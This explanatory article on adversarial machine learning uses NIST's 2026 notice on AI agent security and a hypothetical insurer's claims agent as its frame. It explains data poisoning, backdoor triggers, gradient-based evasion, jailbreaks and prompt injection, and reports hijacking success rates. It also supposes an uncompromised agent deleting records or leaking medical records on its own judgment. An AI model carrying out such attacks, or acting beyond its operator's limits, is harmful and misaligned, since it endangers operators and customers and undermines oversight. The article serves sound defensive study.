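# Adversarial attacks and planted backdoors in machine learning models: the first two categories of AI security risk in NIST's 2026 notice

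## How models are trained and used, and what an attacker can change

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning models learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker may tamper with the examples a model learns from, or craft the inputs it receives once it is in use. An attacker may also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that stays dormant until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter.

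The security of models has become more pressing as companies give them software tools and let them act. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked developers and security researchers how to secure such systems. It listed three groups of risk that come from the models inside them, the first two being adversarial attacks and intentionally placed backdoors. In both cases, how much an attacker can do depends on which part of a model's development or use they can access.

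### Weights, loss and gradient

Nearly all the models concerned are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of small calculations, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and passes on the result. The weights and some added constants, called biases, are the network's parameters. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Training sets these parameters a little at a time, through repeated correction on examples.

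Correction needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an example. That measure is the loss, which is close to zero when the network gave the right answer a high probability and large when it gave the right answer a low one. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the slope of the loss: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

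new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The developer picks the learning rate. If it is too high, the steps overshoot the best values, and if it is too low, training takes too long.

*Logistic Regression*, a chapter from a 2025 draft of the same textbook, works through one step with a classifier small enough to follow on paper. The classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive, using two weights and a bias that all start at zero. The example review contains three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones. Multiplying these counts by the weights and adding the bias gives a score of 0, which the sigmoid, a standard function, converts to a probability of 0.5. The review is positive, so its label is 1. For this classifier, each slope is (probability − label) × input, and the learning rate is 0.1.

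| | Input | Starting value | Slope | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on positive words | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.15 |
| Weight on negative words | 2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.10 |
| Bias | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

With the new values, the same review scores 0.70, which converts to a probability of about 0.67, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40. The weight on negative words also rose, which makes little sense as a general rule, but negative reviews later in training would push it back down.

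Suppose instead that someone had labelled the review 0. Each slope keeps its size but changes sign, the three values become −0.15, −0.10 and −0.05, and the classifier gives the same review only a 0.33 chance of being positive. The arithmetic includes no check on whether a label is true. In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples, so a single false label has only a small effect on any one step.

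A language model is trained by the same procedure to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. After "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the training text continues with "all", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.44, or about 0.82. The correct answer is whatever token comes next in the training text, so whoever supplies the text for this kind of training also supplies the labels.

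### One model's path from the web to a mailbox

Training is any period in which someone sets or changes the model's weights. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs. Several organisations may be involved between the first training run and the last use, and Vassilev and colleagues note that this is more common with generative models than with older predictive ones. For example, a language model built elsewhere might end up in an insurance company's claims department.

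A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers of closed models disclose little about their data, but Jurafsky and Martin report that open models learn mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, each holding billions of pages. Developers add more carefully chosen material, such as books and Wikipedia, and filter out duplicates and toxic text. At this stage, almost anyone who can publish a web page could attack the model. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns of malicious content on pages that crawlers will later collect. Some datasets consist of a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its content.

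Pre-training alone leaves a model that continues text plausibly without doing as it is told. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old yielded only another request, to explain the theory of gravity. The developer therefore trains the model further on smaller and more deliberate sets of examples, a step with the general name of fine-tuning. It usually has three parts:

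- instruction tuning, on thousands of instructions with good responses;
- preference alignment, on pairs of responses of which a person or another model has marked one as better;
- reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Many people may write or rank those responses, and any of them can interfere here. So can a dishonest employee, or an outsider who contributes to one of the open-source libraries in the training code.

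The developer then posts the weights on a model-sharing site for anyone to download, which makes this an open-weight model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a widely used site of this kind, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. As a sound model passes between organisations, somebody can fine-tune it on poisoned data and pass on the altered version. A checksum, a digital fingerprint of a file, confirms that the download matches what the publisher posted. However, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in seven other countries caution in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) that it cannot reveal changes made before publication. The same guidance describes model files containing ordinary malicious code that runs when a user loads the file. The weights in such a file may be harmless. Vassilev and colleagues confine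 their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding software platforms to conventional cybersecurity.

The insurer downloads the model and fine-tunes it again on several years of its own correspondence about claims. Outsiders wrote half of that correspondence, so this step is less safe than it looks, even though the data stays within the company. A claimant who sent the insurer a letter two years ago has contributed to the training set without breaking into anything. If the insurer hires a contractor to do the fine-tuning, the contractor can change the weights directly.

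Finally, the insurer connects the model to its mailbox. The result is an agent, which NIST defines as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take various actions. This agent can open messages, look up policies and send replies. For each incoming email, the software combines the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the email and any records it has fetched into a single text. The model produces the next token, the software appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Some tokens form commands, such as a database search, and the software carries these out and adds the results to the text.

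None of this changes the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt alters only the context and the temporary values inside the network, and that whatever the model picked up from a conversation is gone when the conversation ends. The weakness is that the insurer's instructions and a stranger's words arrive through the same channel, and nothing in the design of a language model keeps data apart from commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Anyone who knows the insurer's email address therefore also belongs on the list of people who could interfere.

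### What an attacker may want

Security engineers traditionally sort harms into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST uses the same terms in its notice. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it, for example if the claims agent emails one customer's medical records to another. Integrity fails when a system does its job wrongly in a way that suits the attacker, such as approving a claim that the insurer's rules exclude. Availability fails when legitimate users cannot get timely service. For example, an attacker might send messages that make the agent run very long computations, so that honest claimants wait for days.

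Researchers in adversarial machine learning mostly say "privacy" where other security engineers say "confidentiality". They use the word for secrets about the model as well as about people, so copying a company's weights counts as a privacy attack. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth aim, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. This is a separate category because the attacker may be the user, who can talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions without stealing anything or keeping others from using it.

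An attack can happen before it causes any harm. For instance, someone may corrupt training data to make a model useless, and the insurer would discover the damage only after starting to use the model.

### What an attacker can change and know

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that a system is secure means very little. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues use six capabilities to describe what an attacker can change. The last one in the table is actually a limit that researchers place on an imagined attacker to make an experiment more realistic.

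| Capability | Meaning | Who might have it in the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some of the training examples | Web publishers, hired annotators, past claimants |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | The developer's staff, a contractor, someone who passes on an altered copy |
| Test data control | Altering the inputs that the finished model receives | A claimant writing an email |
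| Source code control | Modifying the training code or the libraries it relies on | A contributor to an open-source library |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing the outputs | A claimant who gets replies from the agent |
| Label limit | Being unable to choose the labels of the altered training examples | A past claimant whose letters an honest clerk sorted into categories |

An attacker can sometimes gain model control without breaking into a system. In federated learning, many participants train one model together by sending updates to a central server, and a malicious participant can send a harmful update. Some attacks require more than one capability. A common type of backdoor attack uses training data control to teach the model a trigger and test data control to present that trigger later.

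The list fits a classifier better than an agent. An outsider who emails the insurer doesn't exactly submit a query, because the insurer's software determines when to open the message and what to do with it, and the sender may never see the output. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues therefore use a shorter list of four. It keeps training data control, model control and query access, and adds resource control, the power to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in while running. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has model control over their own copy. A service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model also gives them some model control.

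Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can therefore compute the loss and its gradient for any input, as the developer does in training. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. The worst case should also include an attacker who knows the defences, and researchers call an attack adaptive when it is designed with those defences in mind. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

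Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker may know a network's architecture but not its weights, or may have the weights but not the training data. The strictest definition of "white-box" requires knowing the training data too, so under it most people who download an open-weight model have only gray-box access. In common usage, though, having the weights is enough for "white-box".

The insurer's agent is a slightly different gray-box case. Someone who learns which open-weight model the insurer started from can download the original, inspect every weight and test attacks on it for as long as they like before sending an email. The insurer's fine-tuning has changed the weights, so the attacker's copy is similar but not identical to the insurer's. This knowledge helps the attacker decide what to write, but it doesn't let them alter the insurer's copy.

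## How NIST defines the two categories

NIST had systems like the insurer's claims agent in mind when it published its notice on 8 January 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued the notice under docket number NIST-2025-0035, and the public had until 9 March to reply.

### What the January notice covers

A request for information binds nobody. US agencies use such requests to gather evidence before they decide what to do, and NIST said only that the answers "may inform" its evaluations of AI systems and its technical guidelines. The three categories of risk take up one sentence in the background section, and NIST doesn't treat them as an official classification. It defines none of the terms in that sentence, but it refers readers to several of its own publications, including the taxonomy by Vassilev and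 colleagues. None of the 24 main questions that follow mentions backdoors or data poisoning, or asks respondents to sort their answers by category. The closest is a question about what documentation a model's developer could give to companies that build agents on the model.

NIST wanted to hear about agents whose actions affect "external state", by which it means lasting changes outside the agent itself. The claims agent qualifies because it sends replies to customers. If it only summarised emails for a clerk, it probably wouldn't. NIST set aside chatbots, and also systems that fetch documents to help a model answer, unless they act autonomously. It did not want comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks either. Nor was it focusing on weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faults in the way a program checks passwords or manages memory. That leaves the three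 groups of risk that come from the models themselves:

1. adversarial attacks at training or inference time, with data poisoning (tampering with training examples) and indirect prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model reads) as examples;
2. "models with intentionally placed backdoors";
3. uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example through specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose.

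An attack is an event that someone carries out at a particular time, while a backdoor is a property of a model that stays in its weights even if nobody remembers how it got there. An "uncompromised" model does harm although nobody has tampered with it. The insurer would check for attacks by looking at who has been able to supply data or inputs, but it would have to examine the model to check for backdoors. It could be confident that a model was uncompromised only after ruling out both.

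The word "uncompromised" is ambiguous. A prompt injection doesn't change a model's weights, so a sound model that obeys a malicious email is, on one reading, an uncompromised model that threatens confidentiality. NIST can't have meant that, since it gives indirect prompt injection as an example of an adversarial attack. Its press release of 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, is clearer. There the last category covers actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

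The notice gives data poisoning as an example of an adversarial attack, but the press release, issued four days later, gives it as an example of "insecure models", the category that replaces planted backdoors. The release does not use the word "backdoor" at all. Its categories are in some ways tidier, because they sort risks by whether the fault lies in the input, the model or neither. "Insecure models" is also a broader category than planted backdoors. If poisoned data only makes a model perform worse, the model is insecure but has no trigger and therefore no backdoor. A press release carries less weight than a notice in the Federal Register, and its writers may only have wanted a simpler summary.

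### A catalogue of attacks

By then, NIST had been working on a classification of attacks for more than six years. The earliest draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), arranged the subject by types of attack, defence and consequence. Most of its authors worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. NIST replaced that draft with a new one in March 2023 and published the final version in January 2024. The edition by Vassilev and colleagues followed in March 2025.

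The 2025 edition classifies an attack by five things:

- the type of system, which is either predictive (it assigns labels or numbers) or generative (it produces text, images or other content);
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place;
- the attacker's goal;
- the attacker's capabilities;
- the attacker's knowledge.

Apart from the type of system, all of these describe the attack or the attacker. None describes the model's state after the attack.

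Vassilev and colleagues also give the attacks numbers, in an index that was new in this edition. In a presentation on the changes, Vassilev explained that the index lets people refer precisely to a particular attack or mitigation, and helps companies build products that check compliance. Each number begins with "NISTAML". There is one list for predictive systems and one for generative systems, and both group the attacks mainly by goal. The entries that matter most for poisoning, evasion and backdoors are these:

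| Number | Attack | Heading in the predictive list | Heading in the generative list |
|---|---|---|---|
| .011 | Model poisoning | Availability | Absent |
| .013 | Data poisoning | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| .015 | Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| .021 | Clean-label backdoor | Integrity | Absent |
| .022 | Evasion | Integrity | Absent |
| .023 | Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
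| .026 | Model poisoning | Integrity | Absent |
| .051 | Model poisoning | Supply chain | Supply chain |

Evasion (.022) is the simplest case because the attacker only alters an input to a finished model. Data poisoning (.013) happens during training. For predictive systems, .013 covers attacks that make the whole model perform badly, such as feeding a spam filter junk emails full of ordinary words until it starts blocking legitimate mail. For generative systems, it also covers attacks that steer the model towards particular wrong outputs.

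Backdoor poisoning (.023) is poisoning that plants a backdoor. A clean-label backdoor (.021) is backdoor poisoning by an attacker who cannot choose the labels. In supply-chain model poisoning (.051), an attacker offers other people a maliciously designed model or poisons a component used in a model.

In the index by Vassilev and colleagues, "Misaligned outputs" (.027) covers outputs that an attacker causes through indirect prompt injection. The name is misleading because it suggests NIST's category of uncompromised models, which includes models that pursue misaligned objectives. The index excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it doesn't cover uncompromised models that misbehave.

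The index has other small irregularities. It lists supply chain beside availability, integrity and privacy, although those three are goals of an attack and supply chain is a route by which one arrives. In their chapter on generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning as a supply-chain attack, but the index puts only model poisoning under that heading. They also describe backdoors that work as a universal jailbreak, a phrase that switches off a model's restrictions. Such backdoors clearly enable misuse, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, which a later revision is to correct.

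The index separates the ways an attacker can plant a backdoor, so none of these numbers stands for "a model with a planted backdoor" in general. Poisoned training examples fall under .021 or .023, malicious updates in federated learning under .026, and a doctored model from a supplier under .051. Vassilev and colleagues also describe altering the training code or the structure of the network, but they give neither method its own number. Someone who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model without knowing the model's history therefore can't tell which number applies.

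The glossary has no entry for "backdoor" alone. The closest is "trojan", a malicious modification to a model that changes what the system does when the attacker gives a signal. That definition would suit the notice well because it describes something a model has. But according to the same entry, people may use "trojan" interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", which the glossary defines as a change to an input. If one word covers both the hidden rule in a model and the signal that activates it, it is hard to say whether the model still has a backdoor when nobody is sending the signal.

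The passage closest to the notice's wording is in a discussion of supply chains, outside the index. Vassilev and colleagues worry there about models created "with intentional exploits" that users would struggle to detect. They point out that organisations can often audit open-source software by reading it, but may be unable to find weaknesses encoded in a model's weights that way.

### One poisoned web page in both schemes

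Suppose that a stranger buys one of the web addresses listed in a training dataset and fills the site with invented correspondence about insurance. Most of the excessive claims in it meet with a refusal, but every letter that mentions "schedule 9-K" receives an approval. A developer collects these pages with billions of others and trains a language model on them, and the insurer downloads the model. Some time later, the stranger emails the insurer an inflated claim that mentions schedule 9-K, and the agent approves it. (Whether so few pages could have this effect is a question about how poisoning works.)

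In the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, the system is generative and the goal is an integrity violation. The attack begins in training, when the stranger controls some of the data, and ends after deployment, when the stranger sends the trigger. The stranger needs very little knowledge of the model. Backdoor poisoning, .023, fits best. Data poisoning, .013, also fits because it includes backdoor poisoning. If the phrase made the agent send out customers' medical records instead, the attack would still be .023 but would be listed under privacy. Supply-chain model poisoning, .051, fits badly because the developer passed on the poisoned model in good faith and the stranger never controlled the weights.

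Under the notice, the case is an adversarial attack, since NIST gives data poisoning as an example. The finished model also contains a backdoor, and the stranger put it there on purpose, so the case belongs under planted backdoors too, at least if the intention of an outsider is enough. Nothing in the notice tells the reader to choose between them. Other things that might happen to the claims agent sort more or less easily:

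| What happens | Category in the notice | Entry in the generative list |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant hides instructions in an email | Adversarial attack | Indirect prompt injection, .015 |
| A stranger poisons web pages and the model becomes useless | Adversarial attack | Data poisoning, .013 |
| A stranger poisons web pages and creates a trigger | Adversarial attack and planted backdoor | Backdoor poisoning, .023 |
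| A contractor edits the weights to add a trigger | Adversarial attack and planted backdoor | Model poisoning, .051 |
| The developer secretly builds in a trigger | Planted backdoor, and arguably adversarial attack | Model poisoning, .051 |
| The agent deletes records to finish a task sooner, and nobody has tampered with anything | Uncompromised model | None |

The two categories may overlap in more than one case. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during training, through either the data or the training process. They also count offering a maliciously designed model as model poisoning. If the notice uses "adversarial attacks at training time" in this sense, nearly every planted backdoor results from such an attack, and the backdoor category lies almost entirely inside the attack category.

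The exception would be a developer's own secret trigger. A company that trains its model to obey a hidden phrase is not interfering with its own training in any ordinary sense, because the training goes as the company wants. The company is using the model against the insurer. NIST may have listed backdoors separately because of suppliers like this, but the notice gives no reason for the division.

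This overlap is acceptable because a list of risks doesn't have to put every item in exactly one category. NIST introduced its list with the words "Within this category are", which don't imply that the items are mutually exclusive or that the list is complete. Hospitals handle a similar overlap by giving a broken leg one code for the injury and another for the fall that caused it. The two headings also suggest work for different people. A developer can check where its training data comes from and who can edit it. The insurer can't change what happened before it downloaded the model, but it can examine the model and limit the agent's permissions.

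That reply seems sufficient for a request for comments, since people could write to NIST about the poisoned web page without assigning it to a single category. The overlap would matter if someone used the categories to count incidents, because the same case could appear twice, or under whichever category the reporting company preferred. It would also matter if a company gave each category to a different team, because each team could reasonably assume the other was dealing with poisoned data.

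### Instructed and uninstructed actions

By October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) needed a firmer boundary for a different purpose. They drew it in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the January notice used "artificial intelligence", but it describes an agent in almost the same way.

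NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent gets past the limits its operator has set and takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it to take. In a footnote, they count actions that result from a prompt injection or "an intentionally backdoored model" as instructed, so they do not treat these actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

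This is an unusually wide sense of "instructed". If the claims agent emails out medical records because a claimant hid a command in a letter, the claimant instructed it, even though the insurer did not. If a trigger phrase sets off the same behaviour, the instruction came from whoever planted the backdoor. If the agent sends the records because this looked like the quickest way to settle a claim, nobody instructed it, and the insurer has had a control incident. This usage groups prompt injections with planted backdoors and separates both from uncompromised models. Schedule 9-K is no longer a difficult case, since it counts as instructed whether one calls it an attack or a backdoor.

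This line differs slightly from the one in the January notice. Suppose poisoned data had made the agent generally careless about checking who it was writing to, without creating a trigger. The notice would class this as an adversarial attack because an adversary compromised the model by causing the carelessness. Yet nobody directed the agent to send a particular customer's records to a particular stranger. The footnote does not mention data poisoning, and a reader could defend either classification.

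A customer might also type a trigger phrase by accident. The footnote covers actions "resulting from" a backdoored model and does not require an attacker to be present at the time, so the agent's response would apparently count as instructed even though no one was instructing it.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the agent is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical machinery.

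The definition depends on the cause of an action, which an operator may not know at first. When the insurer discovers that its agent has been sending out medical records, it will not yet know whether an email contained hidden commands or the weights contain a trigger. Emails are fairly easy to search, but a backdoor may be much harder to find. Until the insurer has ruled one out, it can't be sure that the action was uninstructed.

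### The responses and the next edition

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup from the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counts more than 80 substantive comments on the January notice. In one of them, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another Washington think tank, put backdoor attacks first among the vulnerabilities of agents. FDD described these attacks as manipulating a model so that it behaves normally until a trigger makes it produce wrong outputs or take unauthorised actions.

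That description combines the attacker's manipulation and the model's hidden rule, which NIST had listed separately. FDD also pointed out that a trigger could easily arrive in the many public submissions and contractors' documents that federal agencies process. Any of these could contain the phrase, pattern or invisible code that activates a backdoor, so if an agent reads them, the attacker needs no special access on the day of the attack. A single comment is weak evidence of how other respondents understood the categories, but it shows that a reader could take a backdoor to be a kind of attack.

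NIST has since published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues. Maia Hamin also co-wrote the 2025 taxonomy, and Peter Cihon, who co-wrote the summary, was the official contact for the notice.

NIST (2025) announced with the 2025 edition of the taxonomy that it planned to update it every year. The next version appeared on 9 November 2026 as a public draft with a new number, SP 2400-102e2026, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agents and their mitigations, and it has a new index for those attacks alongside a general one. The draft is closer to the subject of the January notice than the 2025 edition, which had only a two-paragraph section on agent security.

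The classification principle appears unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues' abstract again arranges the subject by learning method, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If the new index of attacks on agents follows that arrangement, it will again number the poisoned web page according to what the attacker did, and a backdoor of unknown origin will still be hard to classify.

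## Adversarial inputs at inference time

An attacker who can't access a model's weights can still choose its inputs. Altering an input to fool a classifier is called evasion, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial example works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Researchers developed the mathematics mainly on images, because a pixel's brightness is a number that an attacker can change slightly.

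### Following the gradient uphill

Training holds the examples fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. Evasion holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, x is the original input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The change δ has one entry for each number in the input, ‖δ‖ is its overall size, and ε is the largest size allowed. Many experiments measure size by the largest single entry, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. This limit is only a rough substitute for requiring that a person wouldn't notice the change. For example, shifting a whole picture one pixel to the left can far exceed the limit, even though the picture looks the same.

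The fast gradient sign method solves the problem approximately in one step. The attacker computes how steeply the loss rises with each input, ignores everything about that slope except its sign, and moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In the review classifier, the slope for each weight was (probability − label) × input, and the slope for each input is (probability − label) × weight.

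Take a larger classifier of the same kind, with 1,000 inputs that each run from 0 to 1. Every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and a score above zero means "yes". The correct answer for a certain image is "yes", and the image scores 1.0, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.73. Since 0.73 − 1 is negative, each input's slope has the opposite sign to its weight. The attacker therefore lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the others. With ε = 0.03, the score falls by

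1,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 1.5

The new score is −0.5, the probability drops to 0.38, and the answer flips to "no". A change of 0.03 is less than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each input's change lowers the score by only 0.0015, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.5. If the attacker moved each input up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.05. A classifier can therefore handle noisy photographs well and still fail against an attack that changes each input by the same amount as the noise.

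For a linear classifier, that single step is the best attack possible within the limit. In a neural network the slopes change as the input moves, so a direction that was good at the start may be poor halfway along. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

next x = Π(current x + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, current x, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves the input more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. Forty steps take about forty times as much computation as one, and attackers often restart from several random points because the search can get stuck. A failed search doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a better search might have succeeded.

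### Hidden models and real objects

Both methods need the gradient, which an attacker computes using the model's weights. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the model's score changes, though this may take thousands of queries. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of attack, called black-box evasion, under its own number, .025.

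The attacker can also train or download a substitute model that does the same job, build an adversarial example against it, and send that example to the hidden model. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features, so a change that raises the loss in one often raises it in the other. Researchers call this transfer. A transfer attack is less reliable than a white-box attack, but the attacker may lose nothing from a few failed attempts.

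Objects in the street are harder to attack than image files because a camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles, in changing light, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. An attacker can allow for this by raising the model's average loss over many simulated views of the sign. The limit on the size of the alteration also changes, since a few stickers may alter some pixels completely, but drivers will probably take them for graffiti. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that models classified as speed limit signs, autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes, and a security system that misidentified people wearing glasses. A misread sign need not cause a crash, since a car may also use a map, but the swerving vehicles show that an error can affect the steering.

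### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by 0.03 as they could a pixel value. An attacker who has a language model's weights can use the gradient to guess which tokens to swap and then test the guesses, but the resulting text is often gibberish. Many attackers instead write persuasive prose, or have another model write and revise it. The text doesn't need to resemble any original, so the limit ε doesn't apply.

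The main distinctions are who supplies the text and who suffers for it:

| Attack | Who supplies the text | What it overrides | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's restrictions on content | Mostly outsiders, such as the victims of malware that the model helped write |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The instructions of the company running the system | That company, or its other customers |
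| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through material the model reads | The instructions of the company and the user | The company or the user |

The categories overlap, because a user may jailbreak a model by overriding its instructions. The same words can also fall into different categories depending on how they reach the model. If a claimant types a command into a chat window on the insurer's website, the injection is direct. If the claimant puts it in an email that the claims agent opens while working for a clerk, the injection is indirect. An indirect injection might also arrive in a web page or in a document that someone planted in a database.

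The claims agent reads instructions and data in one stream, which developers have tried to divide with special markers. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns only from examples to treat the text between them differently. SQL injection has a better remedy, because the programmer can send the command and the typed-in value separately, so the database never reads the value as a command. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) draws the same contrast between prompt injection and attacks where the system that runs the commands can enforce the boundary between commands and data.

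They add that a language model is useful partly because it responds to what it reads. A claimant may properly write, "please send the reply to my new address". The agent should often follow such requests, so it would handle claims poorly if it had to ignore every instruction in an email.

### How often attacks succeed

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) is still useful for its method, though its figures are out of date. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated office, travel, Slack or banking environment, and plants a malicious instruction in something the agent has to read. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

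The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time, which mostly reflected how well the model resisted already familiar attacks. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

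CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. A low success rate on a task such as stealing the user's largest files could still matter more than a high rate on sending a harmless email.

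In 2026, a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan provided broader evidence. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and hijacked every model at least once. The models differed sharply in how well they resisted, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked against a resistant model often worked against weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the paper on the competition, turned 2,679 successful attacks into a benchmark covering 41 kinds of harmful behaviour.

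Developers now publish their own rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat drew on Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and, later, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* includes figures for Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* includes figures for a version of GPT-5.6.

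| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
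| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by an automated attacker | 1 | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Rows from different tests are hard to compare. For example, Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 in coding, which may reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model. Within a single test, the attack success rate is clearly falling. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so about one indirect attack in 35 still worked.

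Attacks on a browser agent using Opus 5 also failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, the true failure rate could still be about 2%, and it could be higher against an attacker with a new technique. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A model may sometimes have a clean record because the test left out attacks that would have worked.

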